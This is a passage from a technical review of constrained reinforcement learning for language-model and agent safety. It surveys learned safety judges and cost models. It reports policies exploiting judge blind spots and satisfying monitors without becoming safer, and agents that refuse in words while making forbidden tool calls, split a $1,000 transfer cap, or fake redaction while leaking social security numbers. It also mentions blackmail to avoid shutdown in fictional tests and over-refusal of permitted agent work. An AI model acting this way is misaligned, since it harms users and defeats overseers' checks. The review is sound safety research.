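No published run of constrained training since 2025 appears to have tracked a language model's learned cost against an independent judge throughout training. Researchers have usually used other judges only to evaluate the finished model. In the closest work, *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained language models against a learned safety judge while other judges scored the same replies, but they set no cost limit and used no multiplier.

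Their judge, Jev, is a commercial model that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. On harmful prompts, the basic reward was one minus this probability. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 300 steps each and collected 76,800 replies per run. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, also scored the replies, but their scores were not used in the reward.

Lee and colleagues looked for harmful replies that Jev passed as safe with at least 93% confidence. They compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299, using Qwen3Guard as the main reference. These replies became rarer in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically clear in 7. However, the harmful replies that Jev detected usually declined faster, so undetected ones made up a growing share of those that remained. A version that also rewarded helpfulness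 on harmless prompts cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Llama from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

This is encouraging for learned costs, because training on an imperfect judge reduced harm that the judge missed. The result depended on the form of the reward, though. In two runs on Llama, Lee and colleagues rounded the judge's probability to a yes-or-no reward, and missed harm became more common in both. After rounding, a reply with a 49% probability of harm gets the same reward as one with a 1% probability, so the reward doesn't favor replies further from the boundary.

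A cost limit may have a similar weakness when it is slack. RePO's cut-off, which gives no credit for a cost below zero, is most like the rounded reward. Safe RLHF gives credit for very low costs as long as $\lambda$ is above zero. This allows safety compensation but also keeps pushing replies away from the boundary. Nobody has tested whether this difference matters in constrained training.

The incentive to produce undetected harm was probably weaker in these runs than it would be in Safe RLHF, because Lee and colleagues never rewarded helpfulness on harmful prompts, whereas Safe RLHF rewards it on every prompt. The reference judges may also miss harm. When human annotators reviewed replies from late in training, they found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed, and other language-model judges, including frontier models, caught at most one of the ten. A more capable model could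 also learn to satisfy whatever monitor checks it without becoming safer.

### Staying near the reference model

If errors grow as a policy moves away from familiar replies, an obvious remedy is to keep it close to them. Wachi and colleagues measure closeness with the coverage coefficient

$$C_\pi = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^2}{\pi^{\sharp}_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi^{\sharp}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model restricted to replies that pass the safety model. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as the system concentrates on fewer replies. If a share $\kappa$ of the reference model's passing replies are unsafe, then the system's own rate satisfies

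$$\big|\Pr(\text{unsafe}) - \kappa\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{(C_\pi - 1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}.$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of draws. With $\kappa$ at 1%, a coefficient of 2 limits unsafe replies to about 11% and a coefficient of 5 to about 21%. The bound is loose, and even a coefficient of 1 leaves the original 1% in place, so coverage control can limit how much the contamination is amplified but can't remove it.

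Wachi and colleagues built a sampling method, cPes, that caps extreme rewards and penalizes a high coefficient. It greatly reduced the amplification in the simulation and kept the language model closer to the baseline rate when Safe RLHF's reward model ranked the replies. With the Skywork model, however, cPes returned more unsafe replies than plain best-of-N at $N = 256$ (8.7% against 6.8%), because Skywork's ranking favoured safe replies and cPes weakened that ranking.

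Ordinary RLHF penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the score settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings, but it suggests that the gold score depends on where the policy stops.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the stopping point to the amount of preference data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

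$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

Divergence from the reference model beyond about $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. A tenfold increase in comparisons raises the useful divergence by only about 2.3. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. For safety, this suggests that a developer with few harm labels should allow little movement from the reference model, although Aouad and colleagues tested rewards, not costs. The theory also assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the scores to choose which replies to compare, so it doesn't cover red-teaming, which deliberately looks for the cost model's mistakes.

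Distance from the starting model is also an imperfect guide to where a learned score is reliable. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen et al., 2025) sorted replies by whether they contained any token that was essentially impossible in its position, given the reward model's training data. On replies without such tokens, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs. On replies with them, agreement fell to 58.10%, not far above chance.

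BSPO assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens during training and leaves other tokens' values unchanged. It avoided overoptimization at larger divergences than the usual penalty did. A similar rule for a cost model could discourage unusual wordings that happen to get a low cost. It would not correct errors on typical replies, such as the confident misses that Lee and colleagues found before any training.

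DPO has a version of this problem. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) gives an example with three replies, where annotators compared only $a$ and $b$ and preferred $a$. The loss is lowest whenever $b$ has zero probability, so DPO may give half the probability to the third reply, even though it is worse than both. The paper adds a loss term that trains the policy to imitate good replies, and models trained with it did better than those trained with ordinary DPO. In constrained DPO, the uncompared reply could be harmful.

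### Pessimistic and ensemble costs

Another way to limit overoptimization is to distrust high reward scores. Coste et al. (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and optimized against a conservative combination of their scores. With PPO, this always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small divergence penalty prevented it. The equivalent for safety would be to train several cost models and use the highest of their predicted costs.

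An ensemble only helps where its members make different mistakes. Lee and colleagues measured how much safety classifiers' mistakes overlap in offline tests. Out of 267 harmful replies, Jev confidently passed 30. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of those 30, and WildGuard, another public classifier, missed 16. Requiring a pass from both Jev and Llama Guard 3 would therefore have cut Jev's confident misses from 30 to 15. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have cut them to about 3. Dai, Chen and colleagues trained against conservative ensembles of four reward models and still saw overoptimization, apparently because all four models overrated the same unfamiliar replies.

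Other methods build the pessimism into the scores. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to score the policy's own replies low while still fitting the human preference data. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimizes a policy for the worst case over a range of plausible rewards. Cost-model versions of these methods would treat unfamiliar replies as harmful, which would probably increase refusals. Extra pessimism could be a particular problem for Safe RLHF, whose cost model already marked most safe replies as unsafe in one test.

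Jev's only errors were harmful replies that it passed, which left more room for caution. Lee and colleagues found that requiring 99% confidence for a pass cut these misses from 11.2% of harmful replies to 1.9%, but a second judge would then have had to examine 63% of all replies. HC-RLHF's pessimistic limit, by contrast, allows for chance in the sample of prompts but not for errors in the cost model.

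### New data each round

Red-teaming between rounds of Safe RLHF can correct the cost model errors that a policy has learned to exploit. But the cost model stays fixed within each round while the policy changes, so the next policy may exploit new ones.

Refreshing a model on new data can also damage it. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies checkers for tasks with more than one requirement. In one experiment, answers to school mathematics problems had to be correct and in the right format, and a separate checker scored the format. Training raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 42% to 98%, while the format checker's AUC on the overall task fell from 0.92 to 0.51. AUC is the probability that the checker ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance.

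The checker still recognized badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but nearly all failures now had the right format and the wrong answer. If a fraction $q$ of failures already meet the requirement being checked, even a checker that detects violations perfectly scores only $1 - q/2$, which is 0.52 when $q$ is 0.96. A developer who saw this drop might retrain the checker on fresh answers, which would contain almost no formatting errors to learn from. In a separate experiment with electrocardiogram data, this kind of retraining made the checker worse on answers from other sources and increased later violations. Keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage.

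Safe RLHF avoids part of this problem because crowdworkers label harm directly instead of judging overall success. But a safer policy produces fewer harmful replies for the cost model to learn from. At a harmful rate of 2.45%, a thousand new replies to the evaluation prompts would contain about 25 harmful ones. Red-teaming adds more, but mostly of the kinds that the latest policy still produces. A cost model trained only on that data could get worse at recognizing cruder harms that the policy no longer produces, and fail to penalize them if they returned. Keeping harmful replies from earlier rounds in the training set addresses this.

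### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

Constraints can also be used to limit overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) optimize each reward only up to its proxy point, the value beyond which a higher score goes with lower quality. They trained GPT-2, a small, older language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used an average of several other text-quality metrics in place of human ratings.

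Maximizing either reward alone first raised and then lowered the ratings. The best stopping points, called proxy points, changed when the researchers considered both rewards together, because the two were correlated. Their best method kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. The multipliers could become negative, so training also pushed a reward down if it rose above that point.

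This method did better than a weighted sum with weights tuned over ten runs, and it was more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results, because low thresholds limited the gain and high ones let the policy exploit the rewards.

The same idea would set a lower bound on the learned cost as well as an upper one, since beyond some point a lower learned cost may no longer mean less harm. Safe RLHF's later limit of −3 and the limit of −12 in the HC-RLHF experiments are justified only if a lower cost still means less harm at those values. The main difficulty, which Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, is that finding the proxy points requires some access to the true measure of quality. For safety, people would have to judge replies repeatedly during training, and a developer who could arrange that could instead stop training when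 the replies were judged more harmful.

A later replication suggests the method is less reliable than it first appeared. Dai, Chen and colleagues used it as a baseline with Alpaca-7B, three sizes of proxy reward model and a gold model based on Llama 3. The constraints kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. Many policies have the same average proxy score, so constraining that average doesn't determine the quality of the replies. This is the clearest experimental evidence that the average of a learned score can stay steady while the quantity it is meant to measure changes, although the experiment constrained a reward rather than a cost.

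### New and adversarial prompts

The multiplier in Safe RLHF has no effect after training, so the safety of replies to new prompts depends entirely on what the policy learned. HC-RLHF's guarantee for new prompts doesn't cover prompts that an attacker writes.

A limit on average cost is also insensitive to attacks. Suppose a policy has an average cost of −3 on ordinary prompts and 2 on jailbreaks, so its typical reply to a jailbreak is harmful. If jailbreaks make up 5% of the prompts, the overall average is −2.75, and it stays below zero until they reach 60%.

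An attacker can also retry. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one in 100 attempts is 63%, by the same arithmetic as in best-of-N. Wachi and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated random variations of a prompt made attacks much more successful. A 1% limit on harmful replies therefore protects much less against a persistent user than against one who tries once.

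Pandit and colleagues found that human evaluators preferred CS-RLHF's replies on both ordinary and jailbreak prompts. Such comparisons show that one model is safer than another, but not how often either fails.

Inference-time methods such as InferenceGuard and LARA apply their learned cost to every new prompt. They also select among many candidate replies, which exposes them to errors in that cost. Chittepu and colleagues designed LARA to combine cost and reward in one score instead of using a hard filter, so the theory of safety hacking doesn't cover it directly. But LARA would also select a harmful reply with a mistakenly low cost and a high reward.

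Unfamiliar prompts are a problem for the scoring models too. Dai, Chen and colleagues note that a prompt far from the training data may have no reply that the reward model can score reliably, which leaves BSPO with no safe fallback. A system could send doubtful cases to a stronger judge, but only if it can identify them. Jev was confident about the ten harmful replies human annotators found, so such a system would have sent none of them to the stronger judge.

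## From harmful replies to harmful actions

Every cost discussed so far scores a piece of text. Language models now also run commands, send email and move money, and the harm they do depends on more than the text they produce.

In Safe RLHF, the cost $C(y,x)$ depends on the prompt $x$ and the reply $y$ and nothing else. An agent, in the sense of a language model that works through a task in steps, acts mostly through tool calls, which are written instructions that a program carries out. The cost of an action depends on more:

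$$c_t = c(a_t,\; s_t,\; p,\; h_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world just before it, $p$ is the set of permissions people have given the agent, and $h_t$ is the agent's earlier actions and observations in the task. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of steps, tool calls and results in one task, and its cost is the sum of $c_t$ over all steps.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and the agent deletes a folder called "reports_old". The deletion is harmless if the folder is a stale copy of files also stored on a server, but it destroys years of work if the folder is the only copy, even though the prompt and the command are the same. The cost would also change if the folder belonged to a colleague who had forbidden changes, or if the agent had first copied it to the server.

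A cost model that reads only the text has to give the same score to deleting a folder that has a copy elsewhere and deleting one that doesn't. If the folder is the only copy on 5% of computers, the score that best fits the safe/unsafe labels is $\ln(0.05/0.95)$, or about −2.9. Because this score is negative, the cost model would classify every such deletion as safe, including those that destroy the only copy. More labels or a larger network wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show whether another copy exists. Dai and colleagues didn't face this case because they limited Safe RLHF to single-turn conversation.

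Scoring the outcome raises a different problem. An agent that deletes the folder without checking for another copy gets a cost of zero on the 95% of computers where one exists, although it behaved just as recklessly. Over many tasks, an agent that checks still has a lower average cost. If losing the only copy costs 100, careless deletion costs 5 on average and careful deletion costs 0. But most careless trajectories have zero cost, so individually they provide no signal that the agent should have checked.

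### Refusing in words while acting through tools

A cost model for text might be enough in practice if models that learn to refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this in *Mind the GAP* on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model worked as an assistant in six regulated settings, such as pharmaceutical research, finance and law, with four or five mock tools in each. Users asked for things that the setting's rules forbid, often using a jailbreak. The system prompt was neutral, told the model to verify authorization before every tool call, or urged it to use its tools freely. A program checked whether each tool call was forbidden, and the model's last message counted as a refusal if it matched certain word patterns.

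All six models sometimes refused in text and made the forbidden call anyway. Under the cautious instructions, this happened 219 times in about 4,500 attempts. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases. Claude did so in 7.2% of its text refusals. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message to the user while passing the real social security numbers to a tool.

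The redaction cases are hard to excuse, but the count of 219 is less clear. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message after the last tool call, so a model that opened a file and then declined to share its contents counts as refusing in words and violating in action. In 167 of the 219 cases, the model made exactly one forbidden call. They argue that a single call is hard to explain as exploration, but a model that was exploring would look once and then refuse. Opening the file is already a violation under the benchmark's rules, which is reasonable for patient records but stricter than many workplaces would be.

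Much of the difference between the models also came from how often they used tools. Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of attempts and the other five models in 21 to 33%. Claude made no tool calls in 74% of attempts. Among attempts with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tests two open models with the same prompts and the same bank policy, once as a chatbot and once with a working transfer tool. The policy capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums to get around it. None of the prompts was an attack. The table shows how often each model broke the policy, in its advice as a chatbot or in its transfers as an agent.

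| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B, text | Llama 3.1 70B, tools | Mistral 7B, text | Mistral 7B, tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Only Llama was perfectly compliant in text, although the paper's abstract describes both models that way. Mistral did no worse with tools on plain requests and emergencies. In every other case the violation rate was 12 to 85 points higher with tools. The prompts were the same, so the models' knowledge of the rule can't explain the gap. In one example, one of the models refused as a chatbot to move $2,000 because the amount exceeded the limit, but as an agent it made two transfers of $1,000.

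Both models are old and weak by current standards, and bank transfers were the only task, so the percentages don't apply to current agents. Yu and colleagues also report that, on the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted forbidden transfers 82% of the time in a sandbox that blocked them and completed them 41% of the time in one that allowed them. They attribute the gap to guardrails that suppress harm, but the second sandbox blocked nothing, so the gap must have another cause.

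The split transfer matters for cost models whatever the rates are, because each $1,000 transfer is within the limit and a model that scores steps one at a time would flag neither.

### Telling permission from appearance

An agent can also fail by refusing work that it has permission to do. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from doing forbidden work, using four versions of each task with the same tools and workflow. The first looks routine and is allowed, the second looks risky but is allowed, the third looks routine but is forbidden, and the fourth is openly harmful. An agent should complete the first two and stop in the others. A language model emulates the tools, and judges read the whole trajectory and the resulting state.

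The comparison covers 1,000 such families, or 4,000 tasks, and 17 combinations of model and surrounding software.

| Agent | Completes risky-looking allowed tasks | Blocks routine-looking forbidden actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "uncensored" version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

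These results look quite different from those of Cartagena and Teixeira. The best agents almost never carried out the forbidden action, and their main failure was leaving permitted work undone. The models are newer, and the judges consider what the agent did over the trajectory, whereas in *Mind the GAP* a single call to a data tool usually counted as a violation. The judging is fairly loose, though. Human and automatic scores agreed within one point in 91.0% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96.7% on safety, but the scale runs only from 0 to 3 with a pass mark of 2, so two scores a point apart can be a pass and a fail.

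The two versions of Qwen suggest that some safety carries over from words to actions. Without its usual restraint, the model's rate of blocking forbidden actions was 31 points lower and its rate of completing allowed ones was 53 points higher. A general caution seems to have carried over, reducing both forbidden and allowed actions, and Yang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the full comparison. If a developer trained an agent against a text cost model and measured only forbidden actions, more caution would look like success even if the agent also completed fewer allowed actions.

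### Advice that changed conduct

Anthropic has found a case in which training models to give advice changed how they acted in a very different situation. Its researchers had earlier shown that models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on conversations in which the model advises a person facing an ethical dilemma. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test also improved the test score, but did not improve results on separate audits.

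An annotated translation of Anthropic's post about the work, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), reports that about 3 million tokens of advice did as well as 84 million tokens of cases resembling the test. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%, and including the ethical reasoning in those responses cut it to 3%.

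This conflicts with the results on tool calls less than it might seem. Blackmail is wrong however the situation is described, so a model that has learned to recognize it in someone else's dilemma knows enough to avoid it in its own. The agent with the disk-space task has to find out whether another copy exists, and advice about honesty or care doesn't include that fact. Training on advice might make an agent more likely to check, but these experiments don't show that. Kutasov and colleagues also trained on written examples, without a cost model or cost limit.

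### Safety as part of the reward

Researchers who train agents for safety with reinforcement learning have mostly put safety into the reward. Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, taught agents to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before sensitive actions. Loye, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RUBAS*, rebuilt the reward as a baseline, leaving out the step of asking the user. Their version gives a completed trajectory 1 or 0 by a rule that depends on the request:

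- For a harmless request, the agent gets 1 if it calls any tool.
- For a sensitive request, it gets 1 if it calls at least one tool and every tool it calls is on a safe list.
- For a harmful request, it gets 1 if it refuses and calls no tool.

The reward depends only on which tools the agent used, not on what it did with them. A deletion tool is either on the safe list or off it, so deleting a stale folder gets the same score as deleting the only copy of a file. On harmless requests, calling the wrong tool earns the same reward as calling the right one.

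RUBAS replaces the rule with a checklist for each task. GPT-5.1 writes the checklist, which covers the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. Programs check every item except whether the agent refused, which a judge model decides. The items in each group combine into a score between −1 and 1, and the reward is a fixed weighted average of the four scores. Scoring happens once, when the trajectory is complete.

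Loye and colleagues trained on 2,353 tasks, only 118 of them harmless, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. They measured risk as the average failure rate on four agent-safety benchmarks, and utility as accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use.

| Model | Risk, before | Risk, rule | Risk, RUBAS | Utility, before | Utility, rule | Utility, RUBAS |
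| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% | 83.7% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% | 85.3% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | 24.6% | 28.2% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 71.0% |

The rule destroyed the third model's ability to use tools, which also made it look safer. RUBAS kept all three models usable, but it had weaknesses that the averages don't show. Prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions for the agent to follow, still succeeded 78% of the time against the larger Qwen model. In one case study, a user asked to delete "unnecessary files", and most of the baselines deleted files that might have been unrecoverable, while the model trained with RUBAS asked for confirmation.

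Safety in RUBAS is a weighted sum over four groups of items. If the groups had equal weights, a trajectory with a perfect score except for the worst possible choice of tools would get $(1+1+1-1)/4 = 0.5$, the same as a completely safe trajectory that was useless to the user. Violating an item that the designers mark as strict penalizes its whole group, but high scores in the other groups can still make up for it. Removing the group for tool arguments raised the safety score by 6.2 points and lowered utility by 3.8.

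The computer-use work of September 2026 checks for harm at every step. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, took tasks on a simulated desktop and added hazards, such as a deceptive pop-up, a fake copy of a website, or a document with malicious instructions. A program tests for the hazard after each of the agent's actions, because an agent could trigger it and then restore everything before the final state is checked. Their formula for a task with a hazard is

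$$r(\tau) = r_c(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[(s_t,a_t)\notin\mathcal{H}\big],$$

where $r_c$ scores completion of the task and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of forbidden events. A single forbidden event brings the whole reward to zero.

This formula prevents the compensation that RUBAS permits within a trajectory, but it doesn't limit how often hazards occur. An agent that triggers a hazard gets the same zero as one that gives up harmlessly. Suppose one policy finishes 80% of tasks safely and triggers a hazard in the other 20%, while another finishes 75% safely and gives up on the rest. The first policy scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75, but a 5% limit on the share of tasks with a hazard would rule it out.

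Kang and colleagues used the hazard checks to select good examples rather than using the formula for reinforcement learning. Their model, SCOPE, learned safety by imitating 460 trajectories in which the agent avoided a hazard and 81 in which it refused, along with 2,199 ordinary ones. The reinforcement learning that followed rewarded only task completion. The starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 41.80% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of desktop work, and avoided harm in 5.00% of cases on OS-BLIND, which puts harmless instructions into risky situations. These figures rose to 49.72% and 66.30% after imitation, and were 54.17% and 64.30% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning thus raised task completion by 4.45 points but lowered harm avoidance by 2 points, and nothing in its objective prevented a larger loss of safety.

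Most of the gain came from the 81 refusals. Without them, avoidance on OS-BLIND fell from 66.30% to 13.00%. The benchmark counts refusals, safe completions and accidental failures all as avoidance, so some of the gain may come from refusing harmless instructions, which would fit the caution that Yang and colleagues found.

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps its reward weights fixed throughout training. When an attacker has planted instructions in the agent's surroundings, the reward is $\lambda_U U + \lambda_S S + \lambda_{US}\,US$, where $U$ scores the user's task and $S$ scores resistance to the attack. The last term adds reward for doing both, but an agent that finishes the task while obeying the planted instructions still receives the first term. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-4B fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, while the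 share of harmless tasks completed rose from 59.79% to 61.86%. The attacks rarely worked to begin with. The method also rewrites the agent's safety instructions and a library of skills along the way, so only part of the gain comes from training the policy.

| Method | What it scores | When | How safety enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule from Sha and colleagues, as rebuilt for RUBAS | Tools called, refusal | End of the trajectory | Single reward with a rule for each kind of request |
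| RUBAS | Tools, arguments, response, helpfulness | End of the trajectory | Weighted sum with fixed weights |
| SCOPE | Listed hazards | After every step, to select examples | Imitation, with no safety term in reinforcement learning |
| SafeEvolve | User's task, resistance to attack | End of the trajectory | Weighted sum with fixed weights |

None of these methods sets a limit and lets a multiplier enforce it.

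### Limits on tokens and money

Constraints of that kind do appear in the training of reasoning models, where the cost is something that a computer can count. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, train a model to solve mathematics problems with an average reply length of at most $B$ tokens. Szepesvári, whose two-state problem introduced constrained decision processes above, is one of the co-authors. For a reply of length $L$, the policy is trained on

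$$r - \lambda \max\Big\{\frac{L-B}{B},\, 0\Big\},$$

and after each batch, with average length $\bar{L}$, the multiplier moves by $\eta(\bar{L}/B - 1)$, where $\eta$ is a step size. It can't fall below zero or rise above a set cap.

RePO applies the same cut-off to harmful replies, but here it solves a different problem. When Liu and colleagues penalized length without the cut-off, replies were rewarded for being ever shorter, and early in training the model collapsed into very short, useless output. Their multiplier $\lambda$ follows the average length without the cut-off, so it can fall, unlike RePO's. If a batch has replies of 1,000 and 2,500 tokens and the budget is 2,000, the average is 1,750 and $\lambda$ goes down, although the long reply still receives a penalty of $0.25\lambda$. The method deliberately lets short replies offset long ones, because hard problems need more tokens than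 easy ones. The cap on $\lambda$ guarantees that a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, regardless of length. A developer who wanted to rule out harm would instead need the penalty for harm to outweigh any reward for a correct answer.

During training, the average length quickly dropped under the budget and then stayed near it. On test problems, the model used more tokens. The table shows the average tokens per reply for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without length training, this model used 5,176 tokens per reply and solved 51.06% of the problems, averaged over four test sets.

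| Budget | MATH | AIME 2024 | Average over four test sets | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1,556 | 3,976 | 2,462 | 50.28% |
| 1,750 | 1,516 | 3,803 | 2,410 | 49.11% |
| 1,500 | 1,353 | 3,458 | 2,119 | 48.33% |
| 1,000 | 1,049 | 2,665 | 1,643 | 47.05% |

AIME 2024 consists of hard competition problems. At every budget, the model used at least twice as many tokens on it as on MATH, and nearly double the budget or more. Part of the reason may be that replies could be up to 32,000 tokens long in testing but only 4,000 in training. The cost, a token count, has no measurement error, but the limit still failed to hold once the mix of prompts changed.

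*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) makes spending the objective to minimize and places the constraint on unreliability. In each of up to four rounds, a small network decides whether to accept an answer from a cheap model, accept one from the more expensive GPT-4o, or try again. It may keep several answers. When some sequence of choices would have produced the correct answer, the set it returns must contain that answer at least 90% of the time.

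On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step research questions, ordinary Constrained Policy Optimization spent 4.7 cents on the test questions but reached only 83.2% coverage. The new method adjusts the threshold for keeping an answer throughout training, then sets it once more using 200 held-out questions. It spent 6.6 cents and reached 90.2%, whereas the ordinary algorithm with a similar adjustment added afterwards needed 7.8 cents to reach 90.5%. The guarantee makes the output less useful, because the system returned an average of 2.35 answers per question. But the final adjustment compares answers with known correct ones, while HC-RLHF's final test, which has the same form, has to rely on a cost model's scores.

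Constrained training of actions has gone furthest in robotics, because a simulator can detect the damage that actions cause. SafeVLA trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes the training as a constrained Markov decision process with a separate budget for each safety cost, combined with deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour during development. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of reinforcement learning makes safety a soft objective, so nothing enforces a boundary while the robot is running. This is a common weakness of limits on average cost.

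### Why a measured cost is easier to hold to

Under a learned cost, the policy can lower its score either by doing less harm or by finding wording that the cost model misjudges, and training rewards both equally. The second option doesn't exist when the cost is measured directly. If the cost is the number of tokens in a reply, for example, the policy can lower it only by writing a shorter reply.

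A count, such as the number of tokens, also keeps its meaning after retraining, on a new prompt or under attack, and people can discuss a limit of 2,000 tokens. Safe RLHF's limit of −3 had to refer to the scale of a new cost model in each round. When a model exceeds a limit on a measured quantity, anyone can see by how much and adjust the limit. Going by the table above, a LACONIC budget of roughly 1,400 would have brought the test average down to 2,000. Nobody can make that correction when a cost model passes harmful replies, because it gives them acceptable scores.

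A quantity can be measured precisely and still be the wrong one to limit. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, an agent satisfied the bank's $1,000 limit by sending $1,000 twice. Measuring the total that the agent moves for each request would have caught this. Many harmful actions have measurable effects, such as permanently deleted files or messages to people outside a company, and a developer could limit these without a learned model. Whether the user agreed to the action is harder to measure.

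### What a cost model for trajectories would need

Costs that no program can count would still need a learned model, and that model would need more than the transcript of an agent's messages. To score the deletion of the folder, it needs a record of what other copies existed and who owned them. Snapshots of the system before and after the task provide part of this information, but they don't show whether the agent opened a private file and closed it again, which is why Kang and colleagues check after every action. The model also needs the permissions in a form it can compare with the action. Some of this information should stay hidden from the agent, as Yang and colleagues hide their judges' scoring rules. Otherwise the agent would learn to follow the scoring instead of finding out what it may do.

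Training also has to connect the cost to the step that caused it. GRPO gives every step of a trajectory the same credit or blame, and SCOPE divides the total evenly among the steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and deletes the only copy of a folder at step 17, the other 19 steps each get as much blame as the deletion. A better method estimates the expected total cost after each step, $V_t$, and assigns step $t$ the change $V_t - V_{t-1}$. If losing the folder has a cost of 100 and the agent starts with a 2% chance of deleting it, then $V_0 = 2$. Skipping the check for other copies raises the chance to 10%, so the method assigns that step a cost of 8. Deleting the folder raises the expected cost from 10 to 100, so the method assigns that step 90.

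| Step | Expected cost before | Expected cost after | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skips the check | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Deletes the folder | 10 | 100 | 90 |

The costs assigned to individual steps add up to the whole increase in expected cost, and the careless decision that came before any damage receives a share. Safe RLHF's cost critic already assigns cost this way to the tokens of a single reply. For an agent, the critic would have to predict how the world will respond as well as what the policy will do next. The method would also handle harm that comes only from a combination of steps. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an attack that combines individually harmless tool calls into harmful sequences and succeeds more than 90% of the time. Their own rules, which check one call at a time, would miss it.

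The labels would have to come from people or programs. Safe RLHF's crowdworkers often disagreed about which of two short replies was safer, and a trajectory with dozens of steps is harder to judge. Programs are consistent, but they cover only the harms that someone thought to list, and they also raise false alarms. In *Mind the GAP*, 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests broke a rule. In one, DeepSeek's model had already looked up the setting it needed but also requested the full configuration, which counted as exposing secrets. Language models can write the checks, as GPT-5.1 did for RUBAS, but people who revised a sample of its checklists generally made them stricter. Checks that are too lenient would let harm through.

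The training data would need many actions that look dangerous but are allowed, for the same reason that Safe RLHF's cost model needed more harmless replies about locks and poisons. The matched tasks in *AGENTBOUNDARY* would suit this well. Their tools and workflow stay the same while the permission changes, so a cost model couldn't tell the trajectories apart by their vocabulary.

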